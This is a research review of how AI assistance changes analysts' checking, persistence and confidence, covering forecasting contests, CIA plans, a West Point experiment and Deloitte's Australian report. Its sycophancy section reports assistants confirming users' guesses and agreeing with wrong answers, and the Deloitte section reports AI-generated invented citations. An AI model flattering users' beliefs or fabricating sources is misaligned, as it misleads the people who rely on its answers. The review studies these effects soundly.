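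The answers also depend on what people notice and remember about their own thinking. A self-confident worker may report more critical thinking without doing more of it. To test whether trust causes less checking, researchers would have to change trust in a randomly chosen group, for example by showing them a record of the AI's mistakes, and then compare how often they and the others check its answers.

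Shaw and Nave found a similar pattern in observed behaviour rather than self-reports. People who trusted AI more also followed more of its wrong answers. But Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles and did not assign it at random, so their finding does not establish cause either.

### Giving up sooner without AI

Checking an AI's answer often means doing part of the work by hand, so it matters whether using AI makes people less willing to do that work. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. Some participants could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of problems. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers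 right.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with AI could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, so more of the weakest participants remained in the AI group.

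The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone's ability before the AI appeared. The difference in correct answers shrank from 17 points to six, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.24). The reading experiment again found that people who had used AI skipped more problems, but in that experiment Liu and colleagues also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. The evidence that people did worse after losing the AI is stronger than the evidence that they gave up more easily.

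How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% in the group without access. But participants chose how to use the AI, and the few who had access but said they did not use it solved 89%. This suggests that the groups differed from the start in ways the earlier test had missed.

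These results do not show that participants were wrong to rely on GPT-5, because the researchers had given it the correct solutions, so copying was accurate, and wrong answers carried no penalty. The experiments measured what people did after losing help for a few minutes, not how well they checked an AI they could still use. An analyst might similarly find it tedious to rebuild a spreadsheet by hand after watching an agent do it in seconds, but this is a guess.

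Studies of people at work have mixed results. Riva and colleagues describe a customer-support company that gave an AI assistant to 5,172 agents, who then resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The agents kept part of that gain during system outages, so they had apparently learned something from the assistant. In a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' drafts. On a later task without AI, the gains were mostly among senior lawyers, and juniors showed none on average.

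A study of colonoscopies measured how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. The rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% of procedures after the doctors began routinely using an AI system that detects adenomas. Like auditors and intelligence analysts, these doctors search for evidence they might miss. But the researchers only compared results from before and after the change, so something other than AI may explain the fall.

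### What activity logs can measure

Logs are usually better evidence of checking than people's own accounts. Liu and colleagues compared the two and found that about one in six people who said they had not used the AI had sent it a message. Agarwal and colleagues recorded clicks in their Wikipedia experiment, which are direct evidence that people searched somewhat less when they had an AI estimate, even though their accuracy went up.

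The check that matters can still be absent from a log. BCG's platform recorded what consultants typed to GPT-4, but that would not show whether they had read the interviews. Nor would the number of prompts, since a consultant who sent 30 may have spent an hour arguing with the AI, and one who sent two may have gone straight to the notes and found the answer. Riva and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI agents on professional tasks in which people who clarified the goal tended to get higher scores, but people who exchanged more messages with the agent did not.

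The number of sources people open is also hard to compare between AI and web search. Suppose an analyst searching the web opens five pages and finds that four give a company's market share as 20% and one gives it as 14%. Another analyst asks an AI system, which reads the same five pages and reports 20%. The second analyst has opened no pages, but the answer rests on the same material. However, the second analyst has lost the chance to notice the disagreement and ask whether the page giving 14% is more recent. A useful experiment would plant such a disagreement and record how many people in each group found it, as well as how many pages they opened.

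Even with a good record of how much people checked, we can't tell whether more checking would have helped. In the same evaluation of AI agents, the most skilled quarter of workers did better than the agent alone in 74% of comparisons, compared with 27% for the least skilled quarter. Part of this gap exists because the researchers judged skill from the same results. But if the figures are even roughly right, a weak analyst who accepts the agent's work unchanged will often give the client a better answer than one who spends an hour revising it.

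## Does AI assistance make analysts' confidence better or worse matched to the truth?

How much an analyst checks depends partly on how sure they are of the answer. An AI system can make analysts right more often while also making them too sure, so researchers have to measure accuracy and calibration separately. Suppose a consultant answers 100 yes-or-no questions, giving the same confidence each time. Without AI, she gets 60 right and reports 65% confidence. With AI, she gets 70 right and reports 90% confidence, so her accuracy has improved but her overconfidence has grown from 5 to 20 percentage points.

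| | Right | Stated confidence | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 65% | 70% | 5 points | 0.230 |
| With AI | 75% | 95% | 20 points | 0.228 |
| With AI, if well calibrated | 75% | 75% | None | 0.188 |

AI makes the consultant much more accurate, but the Brier score hardly changes because the overconfidence cancels out nearly all of the gain.

The client can even end up worse off with AI. In the earlier example, the four-hour check seemed worthwhile to a consultant who put the chance of error at 30%, but not to one who put it at 5%. If there is time for one check and it catches half of the errors, the consultant without AI cuts the wrong answers from 35 to about 18. The consultant with AI skips the check, so all 25 wrong answers reach the client.

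### Guessing one's own score

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, tested whether people know how well they are doing when they use AI. In their first experiment, 246 Americans recruited online solved 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with help from ChatGPT. They averaged 13.0 correct answers but believed they had got 16.5 right. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, and the 3,543 people in an earlier study without AI averaged 9.5.

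The second experiment included a group without AI, and the researchers promised everyone a bonus for estimating their score accurately.

| | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

In the study's second experiment, people overestimated their performance both with and without AI. AI raised their scores and their estimates of those scores by almost the same amount, so the people who used it were no more overconfident than the others. The experiment does not support the headline of Aalto University's announcement of the study, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

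Participants also rated their confidence in each answer on a 100-step slider from "unsure" to "certain". If the steps are read as percentages, people with AI were about 85% confident and 67% right, while people without it were about 75% confident and 49% right. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 18 points with AI and 27 without, so on this reading it was better matched with AI, although participants may not have meant the slider as a probability.

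AI did not help people recognise their mistakes. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, that person would be more confident in the right one about 62% of the time with AI and 61% without it, compared with 50% by chance. An analyst who used this confidence to choose which answers to check would do only slightly better than by choosing at random.

Participants who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores more. The correlation was about 0.2 in both experiments, so self-reported knowledge accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. People who overrate their test scores may also overrate their knowledge of AI. The result is a reason not to assume that AI training improves calibration, but it doesn't show that training makes it worse.

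People can also underestimate how well they will do on a test. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted how many of six final-test questions they would answer correctly, and on average they guessed too low. Those who had worked without AI were too low by an average of 0.93 questions, and those who had used ordinary AI help by 0.53. The differences between the study's five groups were small enough to be due to chance.

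### How AI expresses uncertainty

A chat assistant usually answers in prose, without giving a probability that the answer is correct. The underlying model calculates a probability for each possible next word, but these probabilities don't measure how likely the answer is to be true, because a false sentence can consist entirely of likely words.

Readers may judge an AI's answer by its length. Koch describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in an AI's answers, but no better at telling which answers were right. An analyst who asks for more detail may therefore become more confident in an answer without learning anything about whether it is correct.

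How confident systems sound can also mislead an analyst comparing them. Koch cites a fact-checking study in which smaller models expressed more confidence than larger ones but were less accurate. If a firm uses a small, cheap model for routine summaries, its least reliable system could therefore sound the most confident.

In a 2025 experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues that Koch describes, participants' confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence the AI expressed, and the effect lasted after they stopped using the AI. Most participants were already overconfident, and the AI made their calibration worse.

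This causes trouble even when the AI's confidence is justified. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed a type of cell that can indicate cancer. They practised first with feedback on the correct answers, then with predictions from an AI that was right 94% of the time. Finally, they took a test without the AI.

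The researchers showed each participant one of three versions of the same AI's predictions. The first gave well-calibrated probabilities, which were usually close to 0% or 100% because the AI was so accurate. The second gave the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. The third gave only its yes-or-no answers.

Accuracy rose by three or four percentage points in all three groups, from around 70%. Calibration improved only among people who saw the cautious probabilities, whose average calibration error (the first term of the Brier formula) fell from 0.063 to 0.041. These participants were still overconfident in the final test, but much less so. When they said 90%, the true rate was about two-thirds at first and 77% in the final test, according to the model the researchers fitted to the answers.

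A system that is right 94% of the time should usually be very sure, but a novice who is right 70% of the time should not copy its confidence. An analyst could make the same mistake by using an excellent AI forecast and then answering a client's follow-up questions as confidently as the AI made the forecast. Someone who has to act on the AI's prediction still needs its well-calibrated probability, so the cautious version, which was better for teaching these novices, would be worse for deciding what to do about a particular patient.

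Analysts can also become overconfident by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose that before seeing any evidence, an analyst thinks a merger is equally likely to succeed or fail. The analyst reads the company's filing and settles on 70%, and the AI then also says 70%. If the AI had used independent evidence, the combined odds would be

7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9

in favour of success, or about 84%. If it had read the same filing, the right answer would still be about 70%. An AI that gives its probability without its sources leaves the analyst unable to tell which of these is closer.

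### How an agreeable assistant hardens a first guess

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to go along with what its user believes at the expense of accuracy. It can mislead an analyst even when the system makes no false statements.

Suppose an analyst thinks a retailer's sales fell either because it raised prices or because a competitor opened nearby, and considers the two equally likely. Of ten relevant facts, five are twice as likely if the prices were to blame and five are twice as likely if the competitor was, so together they leave the odds even. The analyst mentions the price theory to an assistant, which replies with three of the facts that support it. If the analyst treats these as a fair sample, the odds in favour of the price theory become 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%.

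Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a general version of this result. A person who has seen evidence d₀ believes each explanation h with probability p(h | d₀). They pick one explanation in proportion to these probabilities and tell the AI. The AI replies with an example, d₁, of what they would see if that explanation were true, and they update their beliefs as if the example had come from the world. Averaged over the explanations they might pick and the examples they might get,

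average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

so the AI's reply brings people no closer to the truth on average. Each person nevertheless becomes surer of the explanation they picked. If 60 of 100 analysts start out blaming the prices and 40 the competitor, a long enough conversation will leave about 60 nearly certain of one explanation and 40 nearly certain of the other, whichever is true. The proof assumes that people don't notice how the AI chooses its examples. An analyst who does notice can give them less weight.

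Batista and Griffiths tested this with a version of Wason's number puzzle, in which 557 people recruited online had to find the rule behind 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, an assistant based on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence.

| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
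|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The ordinary assistant, which had no special instructions, had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses, and it left people badly overconfident. Confidence fell by 56.8 points in the random-sequence group, so it must have started at 56.8 or more. Everyone gave their first rating before the AI had chosen any sequences, so the other groups probably started at about the same level. People with the ordinary assistant were therefore probably over 60% confident on average by the end, although only about 6% of them had found the rule.

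Sequences that contradicted a guess helped less than random ones, perhaps because they could suggest another wrong rule. For example, 2, 8, 14 rules out "goes up by two" but fits "goes up in equal steps". The difference in discovery between sequences chosen to contradict and those chosen to confirm could be due to chance. The difference between the ordinary assistant and random sequences is much clearer, but that comparison was exploratory. Also, 16% of the random-sequence group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group that got confirming sequences.

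The task took about five minutes and had little at stake, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for analysts. The study still shows a problem that the usual tests of over-reliance would miss, because all of the AI's sequences were meant to be genuine examples of the rule. An analyst could verify every fact in an AI's summary and still be misled by which facts it included.

AI systems also vary in how readily they agree. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study in which models told "I believe the answer is X" agreed with wrong answers 64% of the time on average, with rates from 47% to 95% across seven model families. But in the BCG experiment, GPT-4 usually kept defending its recommendation when consultants objected.

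An assistant may become more agreeable as it learns more about its user. The academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen describes a 2026 study that tested five models with and without context from two weeks of 38 people's conversations. The models often agreed more when they had this context. Condensed user profiles caused the largest increases in three models, but one model showed no significant change.

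Searching the web gives an AI assistant more evidence to draw on, but its choice of search terms and sources can still favour what the analyst already thinks. This risk could be especially high for an analyst who has argued for months that a company's shares are cheap. The assistant might store that argument as a fact about the analyst, then search for evidence in terms that favour it.

### People forecasting with AI

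Forecasting provides a better test of confidence because people give probabilities before anyone knows the answer. In an early trial (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024, *AI-Augmented Predictions*), 991 people recruited online answered six questions about future events. Some could consult an assistant told to follow the methods of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Others had an assistant told to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events happen. A comparison group had a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

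Both assistants made people's forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate than the comparison group's. The overconfident assistant's large benefit is surprising, but one unusual question strongly influenced the results. Without that question, the improvement was 41% with the superforecasting assistant and 29% with the overconfident one. These figures measure overall accuracy, so people with the overconfident assistant could have made better forecasts and still been too sure of them.

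A more recent trial suggests that the benefit depends on how people use AI. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) analysed 77 students and other adults who worked in teams of three, with or without AI, and forecast events on the betting site Polymarket. Ming afterwards sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had used it.

| Forecasters | Number of people | Brier score |
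|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI models alone (average of four) | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket prices | – | 0.035 |

People who used AI to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% to everything, which would have scored 0.25. One would expect this if the AI confirmed their guesses and made them more extreme. But only nine people used AI this way, and those who started with bad guesses may have been more likely to do so.

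The nine people who reasoned back and forth with AI did very well, but they also scored higher than the others on curiosity, intellectual humility and other traits, so their method may not explain their success. Their score was slightly worse than the market's, although Ming writes that they matched or exceeded it. People who adopted the AI's answers scored 0.104, worse than even the weakest of the four models, which scored 0.071, so they must have changed some of the answers for the worse or used the models differently from the way Ming tested them.

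The 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136 as a group, only slightly better than the 0.147 of those without it (lower is better). Ming calls the study a pilot and plans a larger one. Until then, the pilot gives stronger evidence that results with AI vary widely than that any particular way of using AI works.

### AI forecasters and the best humans

AI forecasters have quickly narrowed the gap with people. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists Brier scores (lower is better) from 2024 on ForecastBench, a question set for comparing people with AI. Superforecasters scored 0.096, members of the public 0.121, and the best model without access to other people's forecasts 0.136. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) found that by mid-2025 leading models had better Brier scores than the crowd on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, but were still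 significantly worse than a group of experts.

That November, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described an AI system whose performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Researchers often test such systems on questions whose answers are already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against trusting claims based on these tests, because information about the outcome can leak into the tests.

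Forecasting contests avoid this problem. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were level with superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events.

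The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams do better. It also points out that forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given, so an AI can score well by copying the market. Good Judgment supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients and has an interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable.

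Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest rates, in which an AI did about as well as the market. Before a rate cut in September 2025, superforecasters put the chance at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% for a time. The superforecasters were right, but a single event is very weak evidence about calibration. If the true chance had been 92%, someone who said 100% would still have had a 92% chance of being right.

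Metaculus compares AI systems with active human forecasters. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question on the site's scoring scale, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 2026 difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935), but four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to the public, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

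de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reverses his view of a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, though he now works with an AI forecasting company. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions and that ordinary chat models are about six months behind the specialised systems. It is less clear how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

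Analysts' clients often ask conditional questions, such as what will happen if they buy a company or expand a programme. There is some encouraging evidence on programmes. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) had AI predict the results of economics studies first shared in 2026, after the main model's training data ended, and concluded that the AI's forecasts can be useful starting estimates for policy.

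As with earnings forecasts, an analyst who has no special information should probably leave a good AI forecaster's probability unchanged, at least on questions like those in the contests.

### What a study of working analysts would need

None of these experiments on confidence set out to recruit working analysts. The participants were mostly online volunteers, students and novices. The professional forecasters at Metaculus competed against AI instead of using it. Neither the farm trial nor the FactSet study can show whether practitioners' confidence matched the truth, because the farm trial recorded confidence in judgement calls that had no correct answers, while the FactSet study had correct answers but didn't record the analysts' confidence.

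Sell-side analysts would be good to study because companies soon report the earnings they forecast. Before each announcement, an analyst could state the probability that the company will earn more than, say, $2.30 a share. A random draw would decide whether the analyst could use AI for that company. Comparing each analyst's forecasts with and without AI would keep differences in skill between analysts from distorting the result.

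The researchers would need to record the AI's probability and the analyst's probability before and after seeing the AI's answer. They could then tell whether an overconfident analyst had copied the AI's confidence or become more confident than the AI. Some analysts should see the AI's answer before giving any view of their own, since many people work that way and asking for an initial view may change how they use AI.

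The study would also have to be large. Suppose claims that analysts make with 80% confidence come true 80% of the time without AI and 70% of the time with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 290 such claims made with AI and 290 made without it. They would need more if the outcomes were related, as they are when many companies report in the same quarter. A brokerage with 50 analysts could collect 600 of these claims in a year if each analyst made one a month, but measuring a single analyst's calibration would take much longer.

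Intelligence agencies could do something similar with questions that have clear answers within a few months, such as whether a government will hold an election on time. That would leave out many of their hardest judgements, including whether a country is secretly building a weapon. Analysts who are well calibrated on the short-term questions may still be overconfident on the others.

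## What does the record show in intelligence, consulting, audit and government?

The CIA is building AI into the software its analysts use. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgements, edit their writing and compare drafts with the agency's standards for analysis, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). They would also sort incoming material and point out trends. Ellis expects officers to be managing teams of AI agents within a decade. The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and has used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time.

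Accounts differ on how much of that report AI produced. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as the work of AI alone, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* calls it fully autonomous. SCSP, which hosted Ellis's speech, calls it "AI-assisted" in *AI+Intelligence Summit*, which could mean anything from translating the sources to writing a draft that an analyst approved. None of these accounts gives the report's subject or compares it with an analyst's work on the same question, so they show that the CIA can produce a report with AI but not whether the report was any good.

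### Drafting judgements and testing them

Ellis said the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That is hard to reconcile with having it help draft key judgements, the main conclusions of an assessment, because choosing what belongs in them is a large part of the thinking. Suppose an analyst is assessing whether a foreign government will survive the year. The AI writes that the government probably will because the army is loyal, but leaves out a report that the treasury has stopped paying soldiers. An analyst who checks the draft sentence by sentence will find nothing false in it. In the farm trial, the agent usually stated its position before the analyst had formed one, and a drafting assistant could influence intelligence analysts in the same way.

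Using software to compare a finished draft with the standards seems safer, since the analyst has already reached a view. It could flag a sentence that combines a likelihood with a confidence level, which ODNI forbids, or a judgement made without considering an alternative explanation. These checks would take little effort, but a draft can pass them all and still be wrong.

AI could help more by searching the government's own files. For example, it might have shown the Army's specialists the published dimensions of Iraq's rocket, which they lacked when they misjudged the aluminium tubes. The Decoder reports that the CIA's assistants should also help verify findings, so the agency may intend a similar use.

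The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has emphasised speed. In June 2026 he said the agency would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct" (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). He also said that only people can decide which path to follow. Correcting course works well for buying software, because staff soon find out if a program is useless, but less well for judgements about secret weapons programmes, where an agency may not learn of its mistake for years.

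Officials mostly mention measures of success that track volume. Ratcliffe cited nearly 400 acquisitions in six months. Wayne McCool, a former CIA executive, told the April summit that success should be judged by scalability and completeness. He also wanted analysts to experiment without exposing policymakers to unrefined results, which would limit the damage from mistakes. But an agency could do well on all these measures while its analysts' judgements became less accurate.

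### Anticipating the AI's mistakes

In the RAND study *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) examined how AI could help the US Air Force combine several kinds of intelligence to find and track targets. They argue that analysts can predict many of an AI system's errors if they know the limits of the data it learned from. For example, an analyst who knows that an image-recognition system learned mostly from photographs of deserts should be suspicious when it finds no vehicles in a snowy forest.

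Analysts need to be good at the task themselves to do this, and Warren and colleagues warn that using AI could weaken their skills. They recommend a plan to prevent this, and advise the Air Force to introduce few tools and choose ones that fit existing work, because staff get tired of learning new ones. This is expert advice based partly on examining the risks of a hypothetical system. It does not measure how analysts perform with a real one.

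Errors are harder to anticipate when an opponent is trying to cause them. A system that misreads 2% of ordinary documents may misread a far higher share of documents that a foreign intelligence service wrote to deceive it. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI systems that investigate using publicly available material, cites a study in which professional threat hunters judged deceptive content to be genuine. The study had only ten participants, too few to establish how often professionals are fooled.

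The same review found that researchers had measured hallucination, in which an AI system produces false statements or sources, in only one of the systems it covered. Good benchmark scores had not shown that the systems worked in real operations. Experienced cyber-intelligence professionals who knew little about language models gave hallucinations and the difficulty of verification as their main reasons for not adopting the models. Their caution seems reasonable given how few measurements are available.

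Nearly 100 false reports on Iraq's biological weapons came from a single source, known as Curveball. An AI assistant could repeat this kind of failure by summarising the reports as 100 pieces of evidence, which would make the case look stronger than it was. It could also help the analyst avoid the mistake by tracing each report to its origin and showing that they all came from one person. An agency would learn more from testing an assistant on old case files of this kind than from counting its AI projects.

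*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research on military targeting in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. With 20 people using an AI system called Maven, the corps performed about as well as a targeting cell in the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. However, 20 people have far less time between them to question what the system shows them.

### West Point cadets and wrong advice

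Kahn and colleagues tested whether future army officers follow wrong advice from AI more or less often than other people. In May 2025, they ran an online experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same experiment in 2022.

Participants looked at the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail and decided whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, after they answered, they received a recommendation that the researchers said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and they could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and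 whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

The main results cover the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer, so changing a right answer to a wrong one in these rounds is over-reliance in the strict sense.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
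| Estimated rate when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |

The percentages in the second row look low partly because the AI was right in about half of those rounds, so it could not mislead anyone in them. The third row covers only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusts for differences between the groups in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. On both measures, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

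Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested, while this description made almost no difference to the public. Whether the source was human or AI made little difference to the cadets. Paying attention to how well a system has been tested is a good habit for analysts too, although in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

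Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, which includes courses on working with AI, may explain the difference. The experiment offers limited support for this. Cadets knew more about AI than the public, but respondents with more knowledge and experience of AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. The three-year gap between the surveys is another problem, because ChatGPT came out in between and many people may have learned from it that AI makes mistakes. The cadets' result also depends on only 20 errors.

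### Did people reject good advice?

Rejecting a computer system's correct output can do as much harm as accepting its errors. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the easier rounds and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that people were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, but the counts do not seem to support this. The study counts 229 rejections of correct advice in the cadets' 516 rounds, but the AI was right in only about half of those rounds, or 258. Even cadets who guessed every answer would have agreed with the AI in about half of those 258, leaving only about 129 rounds in which they could have rejected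 its advice.

The 229 "rejections" therefore probably include many cases where a cadet had already answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed. If so, the experiment gives no reliable estimate of how often people refused good advice. The figures for following bad advice do not have this problem, because cadets were counted only if they changed their answer.

### From cadets to analysts

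The cadets were undergraduates who had a few seconds to choose between two answers, using a guide to the aircraft's features. An intelligence analyst may spend weeks on a question with no such guide, and may receive a draft full of arguments instead of a one-word recommendation. The experiment did not use a chatbot, although Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) describes the cadets as less likely to trust a mistaken one. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training was probably not typical of the military.

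The experiment also could not test whether people miss something because a machine failed to point it out, since participants always saw the aircraft before receiving advice. This may be the error that matters most for the CIA's plans. Analysts run this risk if they read only the 50 reports that an AI has selected from 5,000. Researchers could measure it by planting an important report among the 4,950 that the AI left out and recording how many analysts look for it.

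### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

One consulting mistake is unusually well documented because the client, a government department, later released its correspondence. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, whose IT system automates penalties for jobseekers. The contract was worth A$439,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. The department published Deloitte's report in July 2025.

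According to Fortune (2025), Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media to errors in the report. A journalist raised them with the department (DEWR) in August. Letters and emails released by DEWR, and a second set of its papers, show what was wrong with the report.

| In Deloitte's report | What checking showed |
|---|---|
| A book by Lisa Burton Crawford on the welfare agency Centrelink, cited on five pages | The author confirmed that it does not exist |
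| A second book by Crawford | The author confirmed that it does not exist |
| A 2012 law article by Carolyn Adams | It does not appear to exist |
| A judge's words from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order | The order has no such words or paragraphs |
| A reference number for the same court case, given three times | It belongs to an unrelated migration case |
| An article by Michael Vasarhelyi and Miklos Alles | The authors' first names are the wrong way round |

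The journalist also questioned Deloitte's use of a real article by the legal scholar Terry Carney. Deloitte gave it the wrong title and cited it to support a recommendation about the system's design, although the article was about the conditions attached to welfare payments.

Deloitte told Australia's Department of Finance on 2 September that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. Tania Rishniw, DEWR's deputy secretary, complained that Deloitte had told her department the errors were badly transcribed references and had not mentioned AI. Deloitte had also acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, including tax.

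Storyboard18 reports that the department later confirmed Deloitte would repay the final instalment. The instalment was about 22% of the contract's value. According to Region, a corrected version of the report went online on 3 October with more than a dozen errors removed.

Preventing this would have been cheap. A draft of the report had at least 138 footnotes. If each took two minutes to look up, checking them all would have taken less than five hours and cost about A$1,400 at A$300 an hour. Even ignoring the damage to Deloitte's reputation, that would have been worth paying to reduce the chance of losing the final instalment by only about one and a half percentage points. This is therefore a clear case of over-reliance and a fairly clear case of a premature conclusion.

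### Did the errors affect the findings?

Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a review of the report, and the firm told the department that the corrections did not change any finding or recommendation. This is plausible, because the report also relied on interviews, internal documents and an analysis of the system's computer code. A fault found in the code, for example, would not depend on a false reference to a book about welfare law.

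Still, Deloitte was judging its own work, and if its recommendations could stay the same after some of their sources turned out not to exist, those sources had not really supported them. Someone had added them to make an argument look better supported than it was. Consultants did this long before AI made it possible to add references without reading anything, but they had to find a real book first and might have learned something from it.

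Rishniw wrote that the errors risked undermining the credibility of both the analysis and its references. A reader who finds an invented book has good reason to trust the rest of the report less, since whoever let it through may have been as careless with claims that are harder to check. If the main analysis was sound, it lost much of its value because the errors made people doubt it.

### From scandals to error rates

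The Deloitte case shows that a large firm's checks can fail on an important report for a government client, but not how often they fail. Suppose consultants deliver 1,000 AI-assisted reports, 50 of which contain invented references, and outsiders check one report in 50. On average, this would lead to one scandal. If the consultants had delivered 10,000 reports and 50 were faulty, the average would still be one scandal, but the error rate would be 0.5% instead of 5%.

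Scandals also give a distorted picture of what goes wrong. Outsiders can check a report on a government website, but not one that a consulting firm sends privately to a manufacturer. They can confirm in a minute that a cited book does not exist, whereas a bad assumption in a spreadsheet may take days to find, and people may still disagree about whether it is wrong. Invented references may therefore be the most visible fault in AI-assisted work without being the most common or the most harmful.

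It is also unclear how many of these errors would have happened without AI. Experts who have never used a chatbot sometimes misspell a judge's name or give the wrong date for an article. An invented book is much stronger evidence of AI use. A fair comparison would need the error rate in similar reports from before these tools existed.

A firm could estimate the share of its reports that contain invented sources by drawing past reports at random and checking every reference. If it checked 100 reports and found no invented sources, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of its reports contained any. If each report took five hours to check, this would take 500 hours, a modest amount of work for a large firm. Errors in reasoning would be harder to measure, because someone would have to redo part of the analysis.

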